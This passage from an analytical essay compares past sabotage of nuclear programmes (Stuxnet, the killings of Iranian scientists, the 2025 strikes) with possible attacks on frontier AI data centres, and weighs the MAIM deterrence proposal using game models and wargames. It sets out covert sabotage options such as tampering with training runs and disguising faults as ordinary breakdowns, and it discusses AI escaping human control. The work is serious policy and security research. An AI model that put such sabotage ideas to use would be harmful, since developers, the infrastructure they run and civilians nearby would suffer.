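Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, argued that the evidence of serious harm from Stuxnet was circumstantial and that the attack may even have helped Iran. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, Stuxnet made the Iranians more careful about protecting their sites while the rest of the world believed they had suffered a major setback. The political scientist Jon Lindsay, quoted by the Cato Institute, thought that "at best" it had caused a temporary slow-down in enrichment. Cato adds that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew almost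 tenfold between 2008 and 2013, but growth over five years is weak evidence about whether there was a delay of a few months in the middle.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In February 2011 Albright's institute also said, according to Dawn, that Stuxnet had not delayed the build-up of enriched uranium, though it thought the attack had slowed the plant's expansion. Later that year Albright and Stricker wrote in *Iran's Nuclear Program in 2011* that Iran had largely recovered, though the attack might still have delayed more advanced centrifuges. The two sides still disagree about how quickly Natanz would have grown without Stuxnet, which inspection records can't show. A delay of some months is plausible, but the security company Kaspersky's estimate of five years or more is very hard to reconcile with the plant's output.

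The attack was also hard to prepare. According to Aanonsen, its planners spent years on simulations. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Slayton (2017) used a cost-benefit analysis of Stuxnet to argue that attackers have less of an advantage against physical equipment than against information networks. Stealing model weights may therefore be easier than using software to break the machines that hold them.

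Stuxnet also encouraged Iran to develop its own cyber weapons. In 2012 attackers widely believed to be working for Iran wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. A company can therefore suffer retaliation for an attack it had no part in.

### The scientists killed in Iran

Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers killed four Iranians connected with the nuclear programme or related research, three with bombs and one with a gun. Iran blamed Israel. A fifth man, Fereydoon Abbasi, survived a bombing in November 2010, and Iran put him in charge of its atomic energy organisation less than three months later.

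Iran gave leading scientists bodyguards and kept some out of public view. It refused to let international inspectors interview Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western governments considered the head of its past weapons research. In November 2020 attackers killed him with a remote-controlled machine gun, even though he was travelling with armed guards. He had reportedly insisted on driving his own car against the guards' advice.

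Iran's parliament responded to Fakhrizadeh's killing within days by passing a law that ordered tighter limits on inspectors and enrichment to 20%, a large step towards weapons-grade uranium. Enrichment to that level began in January 2021. His death may still have slowed weapons research, his speciality, because some of his knowledge may have been hard to replace. Outsiders could mostly measure only enrichment, so they might have missed such an effect. But supporters of faster enrichment used the political opportunity that his killing gave them.

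Israel killed many more scientists in June 2025, including Abbasi. Its ambassador to France said at least 14 had died and that their deaths had set the programme back by years. Critics replied that Iran had accumulated its knowledge over decades and shared it among many people. Israel bombed the facilities in the same days, so it is hard to separate the effect of the deaths from that of losing the equipment.

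### The strikes of 2025 and 2026

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June, attacking three sites. These included Fordow, an enrichment plant that Iran had built inside a mountain. The mountain protected Fordow from most air forces, but the United States dropped 12 bombs designed for such targets on it.

Estimates of the delay differed greatly:

- A leaked early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put it at a few months.
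- The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, thought Iran could resume some enrichment within months.
- The Pentagon said in July that the delay was one to two years, and probably closer to two.
- The CIA's director said Iran would need years to rebuild several important facilities.

The estimates didn't all measure the same thing. A country can restart a few centrifuges long before it rebuilds a whole industry. Iran also had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when the bombing started, enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's usual measure if enriched further. How long Iran would take to build a bomb depends heavily on how much of that stock survived and whether Iran could still reach it.

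In July 2025 Iran suspended cooperation with international nuclear inspectors, so outsiders lost their best way to find out how far its nuclear programme had been set back. The United States struck an Iranian nuclear facility again in 2026, which makes the 2025 estimates a poor guide to the current setback.

### When states decide to attack

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a country attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. A government was more likely to do either if it had fought the other country before, if that country was highly autocratic, or if the two countries' foreign policies were far apart.

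Fuhrmann and Kreps found little sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deterred attackers, and concluded that states will accept serious consequences if they feel threatened enough. If the same is true of AI, a government's promise to punish an attack on a data centre may not stop a rival that considers the model inside very dangerous. A developer that boasts that its next model will give its country military dominance could make such an attack more likely.

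The statistical evidence is weaker than you might expect from the number of years. The estimated effect of past violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.87 to 4.82, so the effect is probably real but its size is very uncertain. In 2020 Fox and colleagues reran the original data and code and got the same result. That rules out a calculation error, but they did not check whether the finding would hold under different modelling assumptions.

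The sample is also small. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts only a little over a dozen times since 1941 that countries targeted nuclear facilities, and several belong to the same wars. With so few attacks, a study can easily miss a real deterrent effect. Some governments probably also considered strikes that their archives have not yet revealed. The study was designed to explain why states attack, not whether attacking works.

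### Damage and recovery

| Attack | Damage | Recovery | The programme's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vemork raid, February 1943 | Heavy-water cells and about 500 kg of heavy water | A few months | Repaired the plant and strengthened its defences |
| Vemork bombing, November 1943 | Buildings and power equipment; most cells survived | Germany ended production there | Shipped the stock away and lost most of it on the ferry |
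| Osirak, 1981 | A reactor that had not started running | Iraq never rebuilt it | Began secret work on enriched uranium |
| Stuxnet, 2009–10 | Probably about 1,000 centrifuges | Output did not fall, but part of the plant was still idle in August 2010 | Replaced machines and improved cyber defences |
| Killings in Iran, 2010–20 | Five people connected with nuclear work | Unknown | Added bodyguards, hid some scientists and later increased enrichment |
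| Strikes on Iran, June 2025 | Enrichment plants and at least 14 scientists, by Israel's count | Early estimates ran from a few months to two years or more | Suspended cooperation with inspectors |

Physical damage is a poor guide to how long an attack delays a program. The sabotage raid at Vemork destroyed its targets, but Germany repaired the damage. The later bombing ended production there, even though most of the bombs missed.

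### How far the comparison fits AI

A frontier developer resembles an advanced nuclear programme more than a new one. After an attack on its data centre, it would still have its methods and most of the people who know how to use them, so it would probably rebuild. Germany could not copy the heavy water it lost when a ferry was sunk, but a developer could keep encrypted copies of its checkpoints elsewhere, so destroying one copy in transit would achieve almost nothing.

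Chips, like centrifuges, can be replaced, but not necessarily quickly, as the 2026 strikes on AWS showed. Iran kept spare centrifuges and could make more, whereas AI developers depend on a few chip suppliers with long waiting lists. But a developer can try to rent computing capacity from another company, an option Iraq lacked after losing its reactor.

Hiding a site would be much harder for a developer than for Iran. Centrifuges need fairly little power and fit inside a mountain. Almost all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, so a site drawing 751 megawatts, like the one Amazon built for Anthropic, has to get rid of about that much heat. A developer could bury the chips, but satellites could still see the large cooling equipment outside and the power lines leading to the site.

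Keeping the locations of the largest sites secret would therefore give little protection against a state. It could still do harm if a developer also stopped admitting outside assessors, as Iraq and Iran shut out inspectors. Developers have better reasons to conceal a building's layout, its weak points and where backup copies are kept.

Another difference is that Saddam could spend billions on a hidden programme without having to earn the money back. A company that spread its chips among small hidden sites would pay more than its competitors, so it is unlikely to do this without a subsidy, a legal duty or a very clear threat.

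#### A few months can be a whole lead

A delay that made little difference to Iraq or Iran could matter a great deal to an AI developer. Six months adds only 5% to a ten-year bomb programme, but it is the entire lead of the developer in the earlier examples.

A firm can compare this risk with the delay that protection would cause. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an attack will stop its training for six months. The expected delay is 0.6 months, or about 18 days. If the firm cares only about its lead, protection that removes the risk is worthwhile only if it delays the work by less than about 18 days.

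Unlike a theft, an attack on one company's data centre may hurt the firm more than the country. If a foreign state destroys the leading American developer's main site, that developer may fall behind its American competitors while the country keeps most of its lead. Companies should therefore need less persuading to protect against sabotage than against espionage. The exception is infrastructure that several developers share, such as a cloud provider's sites or part of the power grid, because each developer might wait for someone else to pay for protecting it.

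#### Sabotage that looks like bad luck

Stuxnet may be the most useful warning for developers, because for months the damage it did apparently looked like ordinary breakdowns. Large AI clusters also break down often. Meta reported in 2024 that training its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips was interrupted unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or nearly eight times a day. A saboteur who added one more interruption might go unnoticed for a long time.

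If covert sabotage disabled a tenth of a developer's chips for six months, and progress slowed in proportion, the developer would lose about 18 days of work. It would lose far more to a successful bombing, but the attacker could repeat the sabotage. To detect it, a developer could look for failures that cluster in one supplier's parts or one section of the building. It could also check important readings with instruments that the main control system can't alter, a precaution that would have helped the operators at Natanz.

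#### Researchers can leave

Killing a few researchers would probably not stop a frontier developer either, because hundreds of people share most of its knowledge. But the effect on the remaining staff could be worse than in Iran. AI engineers who feel unsafe can resign, whereas Iranian nuclear scientists could not easily leave for a safer employer. Iran could also surround its most important scientists with soldiers, though armed guards do not guarantee safety, as Fakhrizadeh's death shows. A developer would depend almost entirely on its government for protection against a state that is willing to kill.

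## Theory and exercises: could states deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects?

Israel, the United States and the wartime Allies attacked nuclear programmes that were already under way. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) argue that governments could stop dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

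### How MAIM would work

The proposal starts from two fears about a rival that builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. The rival could use the AI to dominate every other country, perhaps even by making their nuclear weapons useless, or it could lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Other governments therefore have a reason to stop the project before it succeeds. They also have the means, because the most advanced AI needs huge data centres that are hard to hide or bury. A government that expects rivals to wreck its project may decide not to start, which makes MAIM mainly a form of deterrence by denial.

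Governments would not begin with missiles. The possible measures form a ladder:

1. Spy on the rival's project.
2. Sabotage it covertly, for example by tampering with a training run.
3. Attack its data centres or their power supply openly by cyber means.
4. Strike the data centres physically.
5. Threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Each step gives the rival another chance to back down. To keep deterrence stable, governments would tell each other which projects they consider intolerable and how they might respond. They would also let each other check how large data centres are used, with AI systems carrying out some of the inspections.

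Under the proposal, developers would have to build their largest data centres far from cities, admit inspectors and avoid hardening that a rival might see as a drastic escalation. The proposal also calls for keeping model weights away from terrorists, so security would have to stop criminals while leaving the project vulnerable to a rival state. That would mean staying near SL3 on RAND's security scale, while the SL5 Task Force is trying to get developers to SL5, the top level.

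Building far from cities would reduce civilian deaths in a strike but make the strike easier to justify legally and politically. A developer might feel safer near a city, but only because a strike there would also endanger its neighbours.

### Could a rival see the project in time?

Wildeford and Delaney warn in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a country could spread training over many sites or hide it underground. Even a visible data centre reveals little about what the AI inside can do. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, adds that developers themselves struggle to predict how capable their next model will be, so a spy who read all their messages would be just as uncertain.

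Inspections would help, but MIRI thinks the argument for them is circular, because governments are supposed to get inspections by threatening sabotage, yet they need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Governments could instead threaten something easier to find, such as ordinary AI projects or targets outside AI, until the rival lets inspectors in. MIRI calls this blackmail and expects states to resist it.

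Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that security at most AI laboratories is so lax that a well-resourced state can already find out what it needs. They add that poor visibility would tempt governments to attack early with or without MAIM, so they see it as a reason to build up inspections rather than reject MAIM.

The reply is convincing about buildings, since the largest sites are hard to hide, but less so about the work inside them. In satellite images, a cluster serving customers looks much like one running an AI that is designing its successor. The point about lax security may also no longer hold once developers harden their systems.

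### Where would the red line be?

Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation without human researchers. This could turn a lead of a few months into a very large lead in capability.

MIRI objects that this is almost the last possible moment to react. A country could also approach the line so gradually that no single step seemed to justify an attack. This may already be happening. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that AI coding agents play a crucial role in AI engineering, and that this is arguably an early stage of AI speeding up its own progress.

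Hendrycks and Khoja answer that recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence in most projections, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that a red line needn't be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test that threshold.

A vague red line works for the power grid partly because everyone would recognise a national blackout as an emergency. Nothing so obvious happens when AI goes from doing 80% of a laboratory's research to doing 90%. Talks between governments could make the line clearer, as Hendrycks and Khoja suggest, but the two sides would still have to agree on how to measure AI's share of the research.

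MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or at large concentrations of compute, which are both easier to monitor than research. But countries would then give up some of the benefits of advanced AI long before anyone knew whether a particular project was dangerous.

### Would sabotage work for long enough?

MIRI expects sabotage to slow an AI project rather than end it, because a developer that discovers tampering can return to an earlier checkpoint. Malware that destroys chips would have to work on different kinds of machines run by different companies, and operators could stop it from spreading by turning off the power. MIRI also cites the limited damage from Stuxnet.

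Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a more basic difficulty in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on the proposal. Hendrycks and Khoja quote their argument that a country loses about as much by halting a project as by having a rival destroy it. Since the country loses the project either way, it might as well try to complete it.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let s be the chance that sabotage stops the project, G the value of success, C the cost of trying, and H any harm the attack does beyond stopping the project. A government that weighs only these things goes ahead when

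(1 − s) × G > C + s × H

Suppose a government's AI project costs $100 billion and its success would be worth $10 trillion. If the attack does no other harm, the government goes ahead unless sabotage is at least 99% certain to work. If the attack would also bring $10 trillion of other harm, for instance by starting a war, a chance of just under 50% that the sabotage works is enough to deter the government. The figures are illustrative, but they show why MIRI thinks the threat would have to include wider punishment. That would make the threat more frightening and more dangerous to carry out.

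Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even if it didn't stop a determined government. The government would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. They also think powerful states could block the supply of AI hardware for months or years.

This claim is more modest and easier to believe than the one in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which held that a state racing for a monopoly must expect rivals to wreck its project before it nears completion. A delay of a few months could still decide who leads if the country being overtaken used the time to catch up. But if the two countries sabotaged each other equally well, both would slow down and the gap between them might stay much the same.

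### Would it start a war?

The United States said in its 2018 nuclear policy review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might therefore leave an American AI project alone, preferring the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

Both sides rely on much the same American threat. Hendrycks and Khoja use it to show that a vague warning can protect the power grid, while Wildeford and Delaney use it to show that China would hesitate to attack American data centres. If the threat covers both, it undermines MAIM. Covert tampering with a single training run might well fall below the threshold for retaliation, but it would do the least to stop the project.

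The danger grows if developers successfully protect themselves against hackers and saboteurs. *Against racing to AGI* argues that governments could then enforce MAIM only by threatening missile strikes. Rendall and colleagues also warn that a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyberattack had compromised its systems, and both sides might expect to win.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence itself. They argue that MAIM reduces them because a government can begin with small measures and signal that worse will follow. They also reject RAND's description of threatened sabotage as "unilateral and coercive", because they see the state trying to dominate everyone else as the aggressor. But the government whose data centre was sabotaged would decide how to retaliate, and it is unlikely to see the attack as self-defence.

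### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), under which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make MAD work. They think four are missing for AI: a clear red line, a clear view of the approaching danger, reliable attribution, and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure about the other three, because a country might not be able to hit back after an AI-enabled attack, its sabotage might fail, and AI might escape human control in a way that warheads can't.

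Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, because a state would sabotage a project it found threatening without waiting to be attacked. They add that the fear of sabotage can deter a country even if nobody could prove who was responsible. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

That deals with most of the list, but Iran is not an encouraging example. It stopped cooperating with inspectors after the 2025 bombing, and it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A government considering a strike on a data centre in China or the United States would face a nuclear power.

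*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the difference between the two situations mathematically. Take the nuclear case first, in simplified form. Let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, V the value of winning, and D the cost of nuclear war if the strike fails. If waiting keeps the peace, striking first makes sense only when

V > D × (1 − π)/π

If a first strike has a 10% chance of working, striking makes sense only if the gain from victory would be more than nine times the harm from nuclear war. A more destructive war would therefore give a state more reason to wait.

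In the AI race, let a be the chance that whoever builds superintelligence keeps control of it, and let D now be the harm from losing control. Building it first is worth aV − (1 − a)D. If a country waits and its rival builds it, the country gets nothing when the rival keeps control and still suffers the catastrophe when the rival loses it, so waiting is worth −(1 − a)D. The expected harm is the same in both cases, so going first looks better however large D is.

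This bleak result depends on the assumptions that the winner takes everything and that the rival will go ahead if the first country waits. Under MAIM, the second assumption need not hold, because the waiting country has a way to stop its rival. The first assumption is doubtful too. Wildeford and Delaney point out that China might steal the weights or both countries might advance at a similar pace. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could preserve a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence.

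### A game about pausing and cheating

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines whether two governments, one leading in AI and the other following, could keep an agreement to pause. In a single round between two public review dates, each chooses whether to pause or advance. The table shows illustrative payoffs that fit the model's assumptions, with the leader's first.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
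|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| Leader advances | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

A government that advances alone gets 10, because its rival fails to respond. If both advance, they get 2 each from a contested race. Without monitoring, each does better by advancing, whether the other holds back (10 rather than 6) or also advances (2 rather than 0). Both therefore end up with 2, although each would have got 6 if neither had advanced.

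The leader can propose a level of monitoring, which the follower accepts or refuses. Suppose that a government that cheats ends up in a contested race, worth 2, if it is caught in time, and gains a secret advance, worth 10, if it isn't. If d is the chance of catching it in time, cheating is worth 2d + 10(1 − d) on average. When d is above 50%, that is less than the payoff of 6 from a joint pause, so both governments can safely pause. Neither would give up more than 4 for monitoring, because it gains only 4 from cooperation.

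The required chance of detection rises with the value of advancing alone. If that value were 30, monitoring would need about an 86% chance of catching a cheat in time. This puts numbers on the dispute over visibility, since governments that think superintelligence would bring world domination would need extremely good inspections.

The result depends most on detecting cheating early enough to respond. In the model, a late breakout is permanent, and nobody can punish it afterwards. Deterrence would need more monitoring if governments discounted the future or might suffer a catastrophe before the discovery.

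*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a game in which the United States and China can choose to sabotage each other. In the one-round version, cooperation brings the most economic growth, but both countries choose sabotage. Adding new "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry worse. The result for repeated rounds is surprising because repetition often helps players cooperate. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds growing risks that both countries share, such as losing control of AI.

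*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that if building superintelligence is dangerous enough, each country would rather cooperate than race, provided it trusts the other to do the same. But it also argues that any realistic commitment to cooperate is unlikely to hold once states think their survival is at stake.

The models' results differ largely because their assumed payoffs differ, and nobody has measured how Chinese or American leaders value the outcomes. The models are most useful for showing which beliefs would have to change before cooperation made sense.

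### What players did in exercises

In the role-playing exercise Intelligence Rising, players typically form four teams representing actors such as the American and Chinese governments and large AI companies. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), its developers drew on 43 games over about four years and found that companies usually ended up racing, and often told governments that safety came first while neglecting it internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military action to stop the leader from deploying a transformative AI system.

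MIRI reports similar results from other tabletop exercises. American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept making progress, but more slowly. The essay's author had not seen a game in which sabotage, or even missile strikes, halted AI development, but notes the sample is small. These results support the critics who expect delay. However, the people running a game usually decide how well an attack works, so the results may partly reflect their expectations.

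RAND runs a different kind of exercise, in which all the participants play senior American officials. They discuss an AI emergency at a White House crisis meeting and recommend what the president should do. RAND published results from four runs of one scenario, and *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reported on six runs of another, called Two Moonshots. These exercises can show which options officials would consider and where they lack information. They are a poor test of deterrence, because deterrence depends on how a rival government reacts and nobody plays the rival.

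Even games with teams for both countries provide little evidence of how often real leaders would attack. If all six runs of an exercise ended in sabotage, the true rate could still be as low as about 61%, at 95% confidence. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* adds that wargames rarely control for differences between players, referees and rules, and that they push players towards action. People who have set aside a day for a crisis game are unlikely to spend it waiting, and their decisions put them in no real danger.

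Players can also misjudge the country they represent. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024), a China team attacked two Taiwanese island groups when an AI system advised the American side, but backed down when the advisers were humans who seemed more willing to fight. The China team's members were all American, and the institute acknowledges that they may have attributed American thinking to Chinese leaders. Any exercise about MAIM has this problem if no player knows how Beijing makes decisions.

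### Stolen weights in *AI 2027*

The best-known story about such a rivalry is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, Chinese spies steal the weights of an American company's most advanced model early in 2027. In response, the US president authorises cyberattacks on the leading Chinese developer, but they do little damage because China has already moved much of its compute to one heavily protected site. Both countries then reposition military forces around Taiwan.

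In the story, the sabotage comes late, fails and raises tension, much as MAIM's critics would expect. But the story's authors chose that outcome, so it can't confirm the critics' view. The story is better evidence of what some well-informed people considered plausible in 2025.

Many readers argued about the dates. A blogger writing as titotal criticised the statistical models behind the forecast, and Kokotajlo later pushed his own estimates back. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected that the story gave the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improved. His objection matters more for sabotage, because if defenders also gain from better AI, stealing weights and disabling data centres could both become harder. States would then have fewer of MAIM's gentler options available.

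### When better security alarms the rival

In international relations, a security dilemma arises when one country's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. A frontier AI developer can become part of such a dilemma even if it has no dispute with the country that feels threatened.

In a reply beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM argues that stealing weights counts as a mild form of attack under the proposal, because it narrows the gap between countries. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. A developer that reached SL5 would therefore protect itself from theft but, in a tense enough rivalry, might create the worse danger of a preventive war.

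The table shows how the same measure could look from each side.

| Measure | What the developer gains | What a fearful rival may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on an isolated network | Theft becomes much harder | It can no longer catch up by stealing |
| Checkpoints and spare compute elsewhere | Training resumes sooner after an attack | A small attack would achieve too little |
| One large, heavily guarded site | Fewer entrances and people to watch | A single strike could stop most of the work |
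| Secret or underground sites | Some protection from bombs and spies | The project is probably military |
| Foreign or neutral inspectors | Better evidence of peaceful intentions, at some risk of leaks | The project may be less urgent than it feared |

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that a government that centralises AI development at a single site to keep out spies also makes the project more vulnerable to one military attack.

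Some strategists think that making AI projects harder to damage would make a rivalry more stable. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on the measures that steadied the Cold War and argue that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient. A rival has less to gain from an attack that can't do decisive damage. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, one of MAIM's critics at RAND, also favours resilience, combined with mutual restraint and assurances.

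Whether they or the defenders of MAIM are right depends largely on why a rival would attack. Hardening should discourage a rival tempted by an easy strike, but it could hurry one that feared the finished AI, since that rival might soon lose its last chance to attack. Good security also makes it harder for each side to see and disrupt the other's projects, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that stability under mutual threats of sabotage requires both abilities.

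Reassurance could reduce the second kind of fear. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could credibly promise not to use a decisive AI advantage to crush its adversaries. The paper finds this very difficult if adversaries are sure the United States would crush them, but more promising if they only worry that it might, because slightly more trust might then keep them from starting a war. A developer can help by letting inspectors in, but it can't make that promise for its government.

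For now, the danger of provoking a rival is a weak reason to leave weights poorly protected. Spies and insiders already take secrets from AI developers, whereas no government is publicly known to have attacked an AI project to prevent superintelligence. Iran's strikes on AWS and its threat against Stargate UAE were part of a conventional war. Most of the security work in 2026 left AI facilities as easy to bomb as before. A developer has more reason to consult its government before moving its most advanced training to a hidden or bomb-resistant site, because a rival is less likely to see that as protection against theft.

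The government may not make clear which policy developers should prepare for. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative to MAIM in which the United States would threaten massive retaliation, harden its AI projects and deliberately make them hard to understand. Developers would then have to do almost the opposite of what MAIM requires. A data centre takes years to build, so a company that prepares for one policy could be poorly prepared for the other.
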